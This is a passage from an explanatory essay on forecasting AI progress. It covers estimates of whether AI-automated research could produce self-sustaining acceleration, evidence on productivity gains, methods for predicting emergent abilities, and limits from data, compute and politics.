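| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

In the first case progress slows, although research never stops. In the second it speeds up, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months, so physical limits must take effect before then. The boundary between the two cases is a doubling in the number of papers, which exactly cancels the doubling in researchers, a condition that resembles the one for a chain reaction.

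Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times software doubles in capability when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a month. If *r* is 3, each takes 37% less time than the last, so the next three take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. Progress can therefore be very fast for a while even below the threshold of *r* = 1.

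Past human research gives some idea of *r*. Eth and Davidson report central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for allocating limited resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They then raise the figure because new techniques multiply one another's benefits and because software gains new abilities that efficiency measurements miss. Each of these effects might double *r*, so their best guess is 1 to 4.

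All of that research took place while hardware was improving, which gave people more experiments to learn from. To estimate progress with hardware held fixed, Eth and Davidson roughly halve their estimate, to between 0.5 and 2. This range includes the threshold, so they call an explosion "at least decently likely" and say that nobody can be confident either way. The result depends heavily on the upward adjustments, which are matters of judgement. Without them, halving the image-recognition estimate gives 0.7, which is below the threshold, so progress would slow down.

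AI researchers could work around a shortage of hardware by running small experiments and extrapolating, catching mistakes before an experiment starts, or working on prompts and tools that need little computing. Long training runs are another obstacle, but more efficient algorithms could shorten them. These remedies are plausible, though nobody has tested whether they would be enough.

### How strong is the feedback now?

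Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham of METR, Althoff and other economists ask how strong the feedback is while AI does part of it. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

In their model, the product of three quantities must exceed one: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much a better algorithm raises AI capability, and how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also grown about threefold, so they set the first quantity at one. They estimate from the scores of past models that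 a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven ECI points.

To keep progress at its present pace, research effort has to triple every year. If nobody hires more people or buys more chips, that tripling must come from the seven points gained each year, so the threshold is about 15% more research for each point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive to meet the threshold.

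Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been at most about 9% a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

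The researchers think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points. When people work faster, total research also increases by a smaller proportion than their speed does, because experiments need computing power too.

But 9% is an average, and the recent figure may be higher. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If a future model scored four points more than its predecessor and doubled the amount of research done, the gain would be about 17% a point on the same scale, which is above the threshold.

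The threshold itself is just as uncertain. It depends on how quickly algorithms are improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates. The rest of this table follows from putting each one into their formula:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (their assumption) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
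| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9% and the conclusion reverses. That estimate covers every stage of training, and the research behind such fast gains may also have grown more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

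Crossing the threshold would also not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. Suppose training depends on two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one. Making that one a thousand times cheaper about halves the total cost. The other process then limits further progress, as the sequential part of a program limits its speedup under Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

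AI agents seem to be better at some parts of research than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the apples within easy reach. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, people had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each further 1% speedup cost very roughly $2,500 of work. Six AI models made only small contributions, though each could spend up to $10,000 on computing, enough to pay people for about a 4% speedup.

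Acceleration could also be limited to work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI systems might then improve rapidly at making algorithms efficient without becoming much more useful in fields where results are harder to check.

This is the easiest of the proposed AI thresholds to look for in advance, because researchers can measure the feedback while it is still below one, as a reactor operator does. But they currently lack the necessary data. AI companies don't publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI models, and Cunningham and colleagues found no estimate of it. They consider tracking the product of the three quantities over time arguably the most important measurement on this question.

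### Can a trend predict its own failure?

Jacob Steinhardt, who applied Anderson's phrase "more is different" to AI, argued in 2022 that predicting AI by extrapolating trends is self-defeating. He listed four times when more of something had led to new behaviour. Cheap storage made learning from data practical around 1995, and faster computers made deep neural networks practical around 2015. Models learned from examples in a prompt in 2020, and researchers described grokking, the sudden switch from memorising to generalising, in 2021. The gaps between these dates shrink from twenty years to one, so extrapolating from them implies that trends will break more and more often.

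Four examples are too few to establish that pattern. Steinhardt acknowledged that his list probably reflected selection bias and recency bias, though he offered to bet on further cases. The examples also differ in importance, since grokking appeared in small networks trained on artificial problems, while the other three changed how people build AI. Many more people study AI now than in 1995, so they will notice more surprises even if surprises are no more common.

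Steinhardt's weaker conclusion, that forecasters should allow for behaviour that no existing trend describes, is easier to defend. Test scores can follow the expected trend while a model learns to do something that none of the tests covers. He didn't want to abandon extrapolation, and he wrote that findings in machine learning often generalise surprisingly far.

Trends in broad averages have been the most dependable. Cunningham and colleagues find that the ECI rises by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used the results of smaller models to predict those of models with ten times the training compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score over a set of hard tasks and 18 points for individual tasks.

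Averaging smooths out the jumps in single tasks, which makes the result easier to predict but less useful for finding thresholds. An error of 18 points means a predicted score of 40% could easily turn out to be 22% or 58%, and people may ignore a tool at the lower score but use it every day at the higher one. Averages can also change pace, as the ECI did in 2024.

### Predicting one ability at a time

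OpenAI says in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast was accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4 judged past decisions by what people knew at the time. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

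The programming forecast was possible because even the smaller models solved some of the problems. When small models score zero, there is no trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu and colleagues addressed this by letting a model try each problem repeatedly until it succeeded. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 1,000 both score close to zero on an ordinary test, but this method reveals the tenfold improvement. They report predicting the programming score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters to within 0.05% before they trained it. That model was small, however, and the method needs problems whose answers a computer can check with little computation.

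In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on examples of a task. This training lets models succeed at the task at a smaller scale than they otherwise would, and more examples lower the threshold further. The researchers measured this shift for different numbers of examples and used it to estimate where the threshold would be with none. They tried this on four tests where larger models were already known to succeed. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would succeed. At the present growth in training compute, that gives about ten months' warning.

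The overall record is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) reviewed existing data on how scores in particular tasks change as models improve, and found that performance followed a predictable curve in only 39% of cases. In others it rose suddenly, got worse or jumped about, and a small change in the experiment could make a predictable task unpredictable.

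Each of these studies began with an existing test. Before GPT-3, few people would have thought to measure how well a model learns from examples in its prompt, so better curve-fitting would not have helped them foresee that ability. Researchers can sometimes estimate when a model will pass a given test, but they have no comparable method for discovering which tests to run.

### If computing power grows more slowly

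Forecasts of further thresholds usually assume that inputs will keep growing. Sceptics expect shortages of data, money and electricity to limit this growth. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 rule, training with ten times as much compute requires about 3.2 times as much text. Meta was training on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (2024) estimates the usable stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, twenty times what Meta was using. By Hoffmann's rule, that would support about 400 times as much compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach that level in less than four years.

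Developers can stretch the supply of training data by repeating text, generating new material with AI or training on problems that computers can check. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent improvements in algorithms are really improvements in data. They suggest that filtering text for quality may bring only a one-time gain, while AI could help produce new practice problems for years. If so, data would be plentiful for skills that computers can check but scarce for other skills.

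Better algorithms may not make up for a shortage of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable innovations help mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which an algorithm's benefit can never exceed the amount of compute available to use it. Research then improves AI up to that limit, and further discoveries have no effect until somebody builds more computers. They add that algorithms may work better in large models only because companies have been building large models, and that researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different ones.

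Political opposition could also slow the supply of computing power. Local objections led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In a METR survey in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, would triple by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong track record gave an 8% chance. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help.

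Slower growth in computing power would delay thresholds but not remove them. If an ability needs a hundred times the training compute of today's best models, developers would reach it in about three years at fivefold growth a year. If budgets stopped rising and only the computing power each dollar buys kept growing, at 49% a year, they would need between eleven and twelve years. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute the ability required could therefore still be wrong about its date by more than eight years.
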